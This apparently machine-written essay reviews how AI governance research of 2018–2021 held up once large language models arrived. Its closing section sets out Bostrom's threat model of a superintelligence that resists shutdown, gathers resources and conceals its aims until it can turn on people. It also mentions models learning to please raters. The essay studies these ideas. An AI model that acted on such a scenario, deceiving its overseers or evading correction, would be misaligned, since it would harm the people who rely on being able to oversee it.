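# How AI governance research of 2018–2021 fared when large language models took over

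## AI governance research before ChatGPT, and what changed

AI governance research is the study of the norms, institutions, laws and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It took shape around 2018 in a few small groups in Oxford, San Francisco and Washington. AI development changed direction between 2019 and 2023, as developers found that one large neural network, trained to predict text, could do work that had previously needed many separate systems. Much of what governance researchers had written by then rested on guesses about what advanced AI would look like, who would build it and how its makers would share it.

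### Who did the research, and for whom

Some of the questions predate the groups. Wiblin (2017), for example, asked in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* who would decide that a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, what would stop an organisation from deploying one too early for fear that a competitor would do so first, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race.

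The Oxford group began within the Future of Humanity Institute, a university centre where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. The political scientist Allan Dafoe directed the group, which in 2018 was called the Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people. GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates in its annual report for that year. A year later it had seven researchers and 16 affiliates, and more than 250 people had applied for a summer fellowship that accepted five.

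OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, had its own policy team. 80,000 Hours interviewed three of the team's members, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, for *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day in February 2019 when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. Clark described spending about half the time explaining technical trends to policymakers, who rarely heard a coherent account of where the technology might go over the next four or five years.

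The large companies had a joint forum, the Partnership on AI. Researchers from IBM, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Google's laboratory DeepMind launched it in September 2016 (DeepMind, 2016). Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists Apple as a founder and describes more than 50 members, including universities and civil society groups. The Partnership's purpose was to develop good practice and give its members a place to talk.

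The best-funded group was in Washington. In January 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's leader was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The title of a July 2019 interview, listed in the reference entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes CSET as a 30-person group. Before its third year began, CSET announced that its total funding had passed $100 million.

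These groups overlapped. Brundage held posts at GovAI and OpenAI, and Remco Zwetsloot at GovAI and CSET. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of the Oxford group. Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI listed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 among its affiliates' publications for 2019. So when several of these groups made the same assumption about the future of AI, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people had often been in the same conversations.

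AI governance researchers wrote for decision-makers. In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe named AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state, and argued that early research should help them make good decisions later. In practice, the researchers' audience was often a legislature. Dafoe spoke to a subcommittee of the European Parliament in 2018, and Toner and GovAI's Jeffrey Ding testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI in 2019.

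### The AI of 2018

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) briefly summarised the state of the art for a House subcommittee in April 2018. In 2012 a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters) correctly identified the objects in pictures about 85 per cent of the time. By 2017 the figure was about 98 per cent, better than people did on the same task. Speech recognition had improved in a similar way, and techniques dating from 2014 let computers fabricate images, audio and video of nearly photographic quality. The technical summary, written ten months before GPT-2 was released, does not mention written text.

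Nearly all these systems performed a single task. For each task, a developer collected new examples of the right behaviour, trained a network to imitate them, and tested it on examples it had not seen. In the GPT-2 technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called such systems "narrow experts" and noted that small changes in the input made them erratic.

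The successes that caught the public's attention came from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that raise the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players this way in 2016, and Dafoe credited it with a tremendous effect on awareness of what AI might become. OpenAI's programs beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI had also used the learning algorithm behind those programs, Proximal Policy Optimization, to train a robot hand to turn objects over. The algorithm was general enough to train both, but each program had to learn its own task from scratch, and the one that played Dota 2 could not move the hand.

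AI researchers generally published what they found. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, called openness a long and deeply held value of the field. They also polled 20 researchers after a dinner discussion in March 2019 and found no consensus. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, some would accept a review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that researchers were beginning to question the habit of publishing openly.

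### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. GPT-2 is a convenient example because OpenAI described its training in some detail.

1. Engineers collect text. For GPT-2 they followed links that Reddit users had rated well, which gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes.
2. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257.
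3. The network takes in a run of tokens, at most 1,024 in GPT-2's case, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The training program checks which token actually came next and adjusts all the parameters very slightly, so that this token would have received a higher probability.
5. The cycle repeats across the whole collection.

In mathematical terms, the model learns the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

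p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Radford and colleagues argued that training a model to predict text could produce more than plausible chatter because ordinary text contains implicit examples of many tasks. Their web pages included French sentences followed by English translations, for instance, and a model that can translate will predict the English half better than one that cannot. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn such skills because they improve its predictions, without anybody labelling an example as a translation exercise.

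Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training). Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same text. In one test, the models had to predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can do only by following the whole passage. Performance was measured as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best earlier result was 99.8. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, scored 35.1, the next two scored 15.6 and 10.9, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 8.6.

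In 2019, GPT-2's results gave reasons both to expect further gains from scale and to doubt them. Every increase in size helped, and even the largest model could still have learned more from its training text. But the last doubling in size cut perplexity by only about a fifth. GPT-2 also did much worse than earlier systems on one of the eight language-modelling benchmarks, and it was far behind specialised programs on practical tasks like translation and summarisation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) hypothesised that more compute and data would bring further improvement, and reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

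After this training, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. First, people write example answers, and the network learns to imitate them. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. For this last step, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm it had used for Dota 2 and the robot hand. Most of the model's knowledge still comes from predicting text. Feedback makes the model follow instructions, stay on topic and refuse some requests, but it can also lead the model to give answers that please its raters when it should correct them.

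### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and at first held back the full model for fear of misuse. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the increase in scale greatly improved performance on tasks that a user described or illustrated with a few examples, sometimes to the level of systems tuned for the task. Developers and researchers noticed, but most other people first met the technology on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI put ChatGPT, a model tuned with human feedback, on a free website. GPT-4, a markedly stronger model that also accepted images, came out on 14 March 2023. The language-model turn is the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when scaled language models became the main line of AI development. By December 2026 their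 successors were carrying out long tasks as agents, taking one action after another towards a goal, and had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

### Judging the old work

Later events affect the premises, questions and recommendations of research differently. A premise is a claim about the technology, its builders or the public that the research relies on, and events can show it to be false. Events may also make a question irrelevant. A recommendation may still be sound after the premise that first prompted it proves false, if other reasons support it.

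Clark testified to Congress that traditional control regimes did not seem to apply to AI, because its capabilities spread easily as software, ran on standard hardware and came from developers all over the world. An argument for relying on researchers' ethical norms depends on those premises. Clark also urged the government to measure AI progress, perhaps through its standards agency, NIST. That advice would stand even if advanced AI turned out to need rare and expensive machines, because a legislature would still need to know what the technology can do.

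Each premise gets one of four verdicts, depending on what happened to it. The examples in the table come from an imaginary 2018 paper on AI in hospitals, and their outcomes are also imaginary.

| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The premise proved right. | "Hospitals will buy AI from outside companies." In 2026 nearly all of them do. |
| Overtaken | The premise proved wrong. | "Every hospital task will need its own AI system." By 2026 one general-purpose model drafts the letters, summarises the records and plans the rotas. |
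| Mistimed | The premise came true much earlier or later than the paper assumed. | "Around 2040, patients will start to arrive with a diagnosis from an AI." They start in 2023. |
| Reversed | The premise looked wrong and later looked right, or the other way round. | "Hospitals will use AI mainly for paperwork." Until 2022 they buy programs that read scans; by 2026 paperwork is the main use. |

A premise that doesn't state or imply a date can hardly be mistimed, which gives vague work an unearned advantage over precise work. The "reversed" verdict also shows that the other verdicts are provisional, since a critic writing in 2022 would have marked the imaginary paper's paperwork premise as overtaken.

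In 2018, scaling was one of many possible routes to advanced AI, although GPT-2's results look in hindsight like early signs of what followed. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, lists ten proposed paths, including evolutionary search, robots that learn through a body and the simulation of whole brains. It describes the focus on scaling as recent. A researcher who gave language models a one in ten chance in 2018, and planned mostly for the other paths, may have judged the odds well, even if that uncertainty now looks like a mistake.

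Several of the people involved said at the time how little they knew. Open Philanthropy warned that its grant to CSET might be premature because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. It also worried that the new centre might lead to regulation too early. Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. He pointed out that H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, yet the attempt to bring them under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on technical details, personalities and bargains that no one could have foreseen.

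This defence can excuse too much. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research lay outside the written findings, in trained people, credibility and contacts. If that is right, checking old papers against events tests only a small part of what the research was for. But outsiders cannot inspect the rest, and a field that counts its own preparedness as its main result is very hard to prove wrong. Later readers also had to rely on the papers. It is fairer to judge a paper by the evidence available when it was written. Few people had noticed language models in early 2018, so overlooking them is much easier to excuse in a paper from then than in one from 2021, a year after GPT-3.

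## The 2018 Oxford research agenda, checked against events

Dafoe published version 1.0 of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* on 27 August 2018, six months before GPT-2. It is a 53-page guide for people who wanted to work on the subject but did not know where to start, and it contains well over a hundred questions and few answers. Dafoe warns in the preface that he concentrates on extreme risks, goes beyond his expertise and deliberately gives no strong advice about which questions to take up first.

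In Dafoe's central scenario, a leading corporate laboratory comes to believe that with a big push it could build, within 6 to 24 months, systems with superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering or AI research. Nobody knows which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to make them safe, or what the laboratory and governments should do. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

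### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to the work of building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, when, at what cost, and whether their builders can make them safe, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the differing aims of firms, governments, researchers and publics, who are like the city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance, like the city's master plan, covers the values and institutions that people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to build them. Dafoe admits that this cluster is the least developed of the three.

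Dafoe's treatment of safety shows how the technical cluster supports the others. On an optimistic view, preventing catastrophe costs developers 1 to 10 per cent of what they spend building a system. A middle view puts the figure at 10 to 100 per cent, and a pessimistic view at more than 100 per cent. Existing institutions may cope if safety is cheap, but if it is expensive and a small lead over competitors is worth a great deal, developers will feel pressure to skip it and governments may need drastic new arrangements. Dafoe includes "we don't know" as another view and does not choose among them.

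In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Dafoe kept the three clusters and added a fourth, policy, by which he meant turning long-term goals into concrete near-term steps. The order of the clusters has lasted too. The 2023 review *Advanced AI Governance* still begins with the technical characteristics of advanced AI, its possible paths and its timelines.

Since Dafoe mostly asks, the premises that events can test are in the sentences between his questions.

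### Narrow systems and Winograd schemas

Dafoe writes that AI systems "remain narrow" and cannot generalise as broadly as a person. That was accurate in August 2018, but GPT-3 made it out of date in 2020. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) calls GPT-3's launch a landmark, partly for the range of tasks one model could do.

Dafoe pointed to Winograd schemas as an example of what machines lacked. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers have to use what they know about objects and containers to tell what "it" refers to.

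In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of machine understanding. A tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun means. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and people score about 95.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly programs came to do well on the test. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on Google's early language model BERT still did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Kocijan's own system reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019. Another reached 90.1 per cent that November, fifteen months after Dafoe's agenda. The successful programs were all language models that their developers had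 trained further on problems resembling the test. Such a model can put each candidate in the pronoun's place and compare the probabilities of the two resulting sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that the models did not have common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations alone reveal the answer. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", it is probably the roof. When other researchers corrected for flaws of this kind, the models' scores dropped significantly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in an email to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the test without solving the problem of understanding.

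An appendix to Dafoe's agenda contains a way of stating the problem. Let E be an important event, such as machines acquiring common sense, and let Y be a target that should indicate it, such as a near-human score on Winograd schemas. A good indicator satisfies

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1

For an indicator to work, machines should almost never hit the target without the event, and almost always hit it once the event has occurred. If Kocijan and colleagues were right, the schemas failed the first condition, because machines hit the target without the event. Dafoe names the likely cause, that people can "game" an indicator. But Kocijan's sceptical reading dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and language models have improved a great deal since. Even if it is right, the verdict is again "overtaken", because Dafoe offered the schemas as something AI could not do, and by the end of 2019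 AI could do them.

### The data overhang

Dafoe lists overhang among the ways AI might improve suddenly. An overhang is a large stock of something progress requires that goes unused until a missing complement arrives. The stock could be computing power that needs a better algorithm, or it could be data. His examples of data are digitised science textbooks "waiting to be read" and the internet more generally.

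A footnote gives a toy model in which the scarcest of three inputs limits progress:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

To apply it to language models, let X be the training method, Y the computing power and Z the available text. If X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, progress is 0 and the text is an overhang. Raising X to 1 changes nothing while Y is still 0. Once both reach 1, progress jumps to 1 with no added text.

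GPT-2 drew on the text that people had been putting on the web for decades in February 2019, and GPT-3 used more of it in 2020. The missing complements had been a training method that could use this text and enough computing power. The premise therefore held, but the toy model gets the shape of progress wrong. Under a strict minimum, there is no progress until every complement is in place, whereas GPT-2's results improved with each increase in model size.

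A few lines later, Dafoe came even closer to anticipating the shift to large language models. He suggested that better language understanding could make it cheap to build huge datasets from the internet, that these could teach machines how different tasks relate to one another, and that language understanding could then improve further. Developers trained models on web text more or less as they found it, without first needing better language understanding, and the models gained much of their understanding from that training.

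Both ideas take up only a few lines. When Dafoe returns to data as a source of advantage, he means customer data, which improve a company's product and so attract more customers, or data that a government collects from its citizens. The agenda mentions lie detection at least eight times, but none of its lists of strategic capabilities includes writing prose or computer code. A careful reader in 2018 could have found the data overhang in the agenda but would have had no reason to single it out.

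### The order in which abilities arrive

Dafoe considers several routes to fast progress besides overhang. Many tasks might depend on one shared ability, AI might speed up AI research, or investment might surge. A system might also cost so much more to train than to run that its owner could deploy thousands of copies at once. Dafoe cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom for the view that progress could be rapid and general, and Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano against it. He notes that past technological progress was mostly gradual and uneven, which favours the sceptics.

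He puts this dispute first because much of the work he proposes next concerns which abilities will arrive, and in what order. If most of them arrived at once, there would be no order to study and the work would be wasted.

Dafoe had treated speed and breadth as a pair, but progress turned out to be broad without being explosive. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write in many styles, so anyone who had spent 2019 working out which of these abilities would come first had wasted the effort. Across AI as a whole, abilities still arrived at different times, and systems could carry out long tasks as agents only years after GPT-3. Dafoe's warning therefore held for the abilities inside a single model from 2020, but its condition has not been met for AI in general.

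Predicting the order proved very hard even for specialists. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents put wiring a new house 17 years away and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, the longest estimate for any task. OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Dafoe's premise that AI's abilities would remain very uneven by human standards also held, though few specialists had guessed which abilities would be ahead.

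Dafoe suggested a place in the order of arrival only for personal advisers. He thought that adviser AI might let citizens take part in politics more easily and with better information. But he thought it would probably come late, because it might need abilities close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can reason broadly across domains. Such help came earlier than he suggested. From 30 November 2022, anyone could ask ChatGPT to explain a bill or compare two parties' tax plans.

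A defender of the passage could reply that ChatGPT may be a worse adviser than Dafoe had in mind, since training on human feedback can teach a model to please its user. They could add that if AGI arrives within a few years, advisers will have appeared shortly before it after all. Neither reply justifies the word "late", because the first widely used product of the shift to large language models was a general adviser, released four years after the agenda.

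Dafoe also asked whether AI that makes people wiser would come before AI that could win a war with a first cyber strike. Opinion differs on whether chatbots make people wiser. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37 per cent expected improvement and 39 per cent decline.

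### Open research

Dafoe wrote that basic AI research happened in the open because researchers won recognition by publishing and believed in scientific openness. Companies did some work in private, but he thought it mostly applied existing techniques and seldom added to general AI research.

OpenAI departed from this pattern six months later, when it held back the full GPT-2. The pattern the agenda had assumed was clearly broken by 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable general model of its day, without disclosing its size, training data or training method. OpenAI had already signalled this change in its charter when Dafoe wrote.

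Dafoe's next claim held up much better. He wrote that openness could end if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic military or economic asset. OpenAI cited misuse when it withheld GPT-2, and both safety and competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Dafoe also suggested that if a close race makes developers careless, it may be better for the leader to keep its methods secret.

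### The odds of superhuman AI

In his introduction, Dafoe reports that experts see roughly a 10 per cent chance of AI that is better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 per cent within two. He cites *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey he had helped to run. In May and June 2016, the team contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) responded. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

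Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve Fᵢ(t) to them, representing respondent i's probability that such machines arrive within t years, and then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The average probability reached 10 per cent at 9 years and 50 per cent at 45. Dafoe's footnote attributes his figures to the median respondent, whose answer can differ from the average. If one respondent in ten were certain of arrival within nine years and the rest were certain it would take longer, the average probability at nine years would be 10 per cent, but the median respondent's answer would be zero.

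Wording also mattered a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, a question that sounds almost equivalent, the forecast for a 50 per cent chance rose from 45 years to 122. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Dafoe warned that the forecasts were not especially reliable because the respondents had no known skill at forecasting, but he added that the more careful approaches he knew of gave a similar timeline.

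Researchers repeated the survey several times:

| Survey | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | not given | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out, the 50 per cent date moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers the late-2019 survey, includes a small group who had also answered in 2016. Their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. In the main surveys, the date then came forward by 13 years in the year ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals, up from two in the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect. Most AI researchers seem to have changed their minds about timing only after the public had begun using the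 technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in April and May 2026, using a less demanding definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a 25 per cent chance of it by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying the first two figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Dafoe's figure was 25 per cent by 2038, so expert opinion appears to have barely changed.

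There are good reasons to think such panels expect AI progress to come later than it does. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled human about 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated it more, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were largely accurate,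 which makes early dates harder to dismiss but doesn't prove their long-range forecast right.

Dafoe's 10 per cent forecast covers the decade to August 2028, and neither outcome would prove it wrong. In December 2026, people could still match or beat machines at some tasks, especially physical ones. The forecast was a reasonable estimate for 2018, and if it was wrong, it was probably too low.

### Do questions age more slowly than answers?

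Dafoe's statements in the agenda about the present, on narrow systems, Winograd schemas and open research, were accurate when he wrote them but out of date by March 2023. The possibilities he raised with "could" or "if" mostly held up.

Some of that success was easy to achieve, because a claim that something is possible is hard to refute, especially when the agenda also lists the opposite possibility, and a question cannot be false. Dafoe's appendix asks for forecasts specified so well that nobody will later need to ask what the forecaster meant. His sentence about advisers does not meet that standard, because it doesn't define how good the adviser must be or how near to AGI counts as close.

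One of Dafoe's questions was exactly the right one to ask: to what extent does performance scale with training time, data and computing power? OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2 gave a first answer within six months, and the rest of the shift to language models followed from it. But the question appears in the middle of a paragraph on modelling AI progress, and Dafoe did not mark it as more important than the questions around it. He advised newcomers to begin with whichever questions interested them most. A broad list suits the training of new researchers, which Dafoe valued above written findings. This one agenda suggests that questions last longer than answers, partly because their author doesn't have to say which ones matter most.

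## The threat picture of a single goal-seeking superintelligence

Dafoe's agenda lists four ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In three of them, people do most of the harm: rulers use AI to make a dictatorship permanent, great powers go to war without intending to, or competition forces everyone to give up their values for power. The fourth is a superhuman system whose aims conflict with human values, and Dafoe refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for that danger. Much early governance work took its view of the threat from the same book.

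### Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom's argument begins with a project that builds a machine about as capable as a person at general reasoning, including the design of AI. The machine helps design a more capable one, which is better still at designing AI, and the process repeats. Bostrom thought the rise from human level to far beyond it was more likely to be explosive than to take decades. If it took only weeks, the first project to start could finish before its rivals had begun. It would then hold what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.

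Two theses explain why this might end badly. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind or wise. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals require the same intermediate ones. Whether a machine has to prove theorems or make paper clips, it does better if nobody switches it off and if it controls more computers and money. Bostrom added that such a machine would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to turn on them only once it was strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn.

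Bostrom did not present this as the only possible future. His book also discusses worlds with many competing systems and machines that only answer questions. But the single agent became the standard case, and it joins four claims that can be true or false separately:

- Goal-directedness: advanced AI will pursue aims over long periods and adapt its actions to reach them.
- A single winner: one system or project will get so far ahead that nobody else can check it.
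- Suddenness: the decisive part of the climb will be too short for institutions to react.
- Concealment: a dangerous system will look safe until it no longer needs to.

The claims support one another. A sudden climb makes a single winner likelier, and a system without aims has nothing to conceal.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a year before the book, presents a mathematical model of a competition to create the first powerful AI. Dafoe cites the paper when he writes that misaligned AI becomes much more likely if laboratories or countries race.

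In the model, n teams compete to build the AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, ranging from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

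Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same s. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, because either project succeeds with probability s and the team loses e if the success belongs to the rival. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

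s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 50 per cent. The formulas for all three of the paper's information settings give these risks when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
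|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity raises the risk, and more teams usually do too, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that the risk also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety, since it has little other hope of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety level to stay ahead of the next team. At full enmity, a leader with a capability of 0.7 and a rival at 0.5 can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, the size of its lead, and the risk is 80 per cent. Adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and careless team is then less likely to win.

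Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise building trust, encouraging teams to merge and sometimes keeping capabilities secret, although they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They also suggest steering research towards methods where carelessness brings little advantage.

The model assumes a race with a finishing line and only one disaster to avoid. The second-placed team gets nothing except whatever satisfaction it takes in the winner's success. The model doesn't require Bostrom's goal-seeking agent. Armstrong and colleagues assume only that some kind of disaster becomes likelier as precautions fall, so their argument would apply equally to an AI that failed for mundane reasons.

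### Drexler's alternative

In January 2019, a month before GPT-2, Bostrom's own institute published *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length argument against picturing superintelligence as a single goal-seeking agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought researchers had applied an idealised model of human decision-makers to machines that need not resemble people. He proposed that they look at how companies develop AI and what customers use it for.

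Companies mostly sell services, and a service performs a bounded task. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system could know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, and translate better as a result, without forming a plan. Its task ends when it has translated the text it was given. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, all its computation goes into translating the current passage.

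Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services. Developing a new service is itself a service, so a collection of systems that can develop any service on request has general intelligence, even if no single component does. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but located it in the research process. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and no machine has to rewrite itself for this to happen. Drexler pointed out that in 2017 developers were already using programs to search for better network designs.

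Drexler also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that it will complete this afternoon, and it gains nothing from surviving longer or accumulating money. He thought AI services could help malicious people and would make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expected very capable services to come first, so that people would have strong AI security systems by the time anyone built a self-improving agent.

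Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, accepted that services would become superhuman in many ways before any one system did, but doubted that they would stay separate. He thought the services might converge on something that behaves like a single goal-directed agent, and that Drexler's model might describe the early period well but the dangerous one badly. Drexler's claim that general agents would offer no compelling extra value also faces a commercial objection. People will pay for an agent that can take an instruction as loose as "earn me some money" and work on it unsupervised, whereas the owner of a set of bounded services still has to decide what to ask for next.

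GPT-3 did not fit either Bostrom's or Drexler's picture of AI well. Drexler had expected many narrower systems to cover the range of tasks, but GPT-3 covered much of that range as a single network. Yet it had broad knowledge without an aim of its own, a property Drexler had emphasised in his example of a translator. He had also proposed training models of human approval on news, fiction, law and philosophy, and using them to guide other systems. This looks close to what developers did next, when they trained language models on human feedback.

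### Language models as predictors

Between 2020 and 2023, language models gave people reasons to doubt every part of Bostrom's scenario except concealment, and concealment seemed doubtful too once the other parts did. The models' main training rewarded them for predicting the next token correctly, not for achieving outcomes in the world. They had no fixed goal, since what they did depended on the user's prompt, and two users could have the same model argue opposite sides of a question at the same time. Companies sold access to millions of people, so no single secretive project controlled the most capable systems. The models also improved in steps that anyone could watch, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4.

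*Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 under the pseudonym janus, turned these observations into a theory. It compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a scene unfolds without aiming at a particular ending, though the scene may contain creatures that have aims. In the same way, a model computes how a text is likely to continue, and the text may contain a doctor, a liar or a helpful assistant. The essay calls the model a simulator and these characters simulacra. On this account, it makes sense to ask what a character wants, but not what the model wants.

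The theory explained a good deal about GPT-3, including why it so readily adopted any voice. It was less reassuring than it first seemed, because a model that can continue the words of any character can continue those of one who plans to conquer the world. If somebody connects the text to working tools, the character's decisions become actions. The theory also applies best to a model straight after its training on text, before feedback training favours one character, the assistant. Further training can make that character more persistent.

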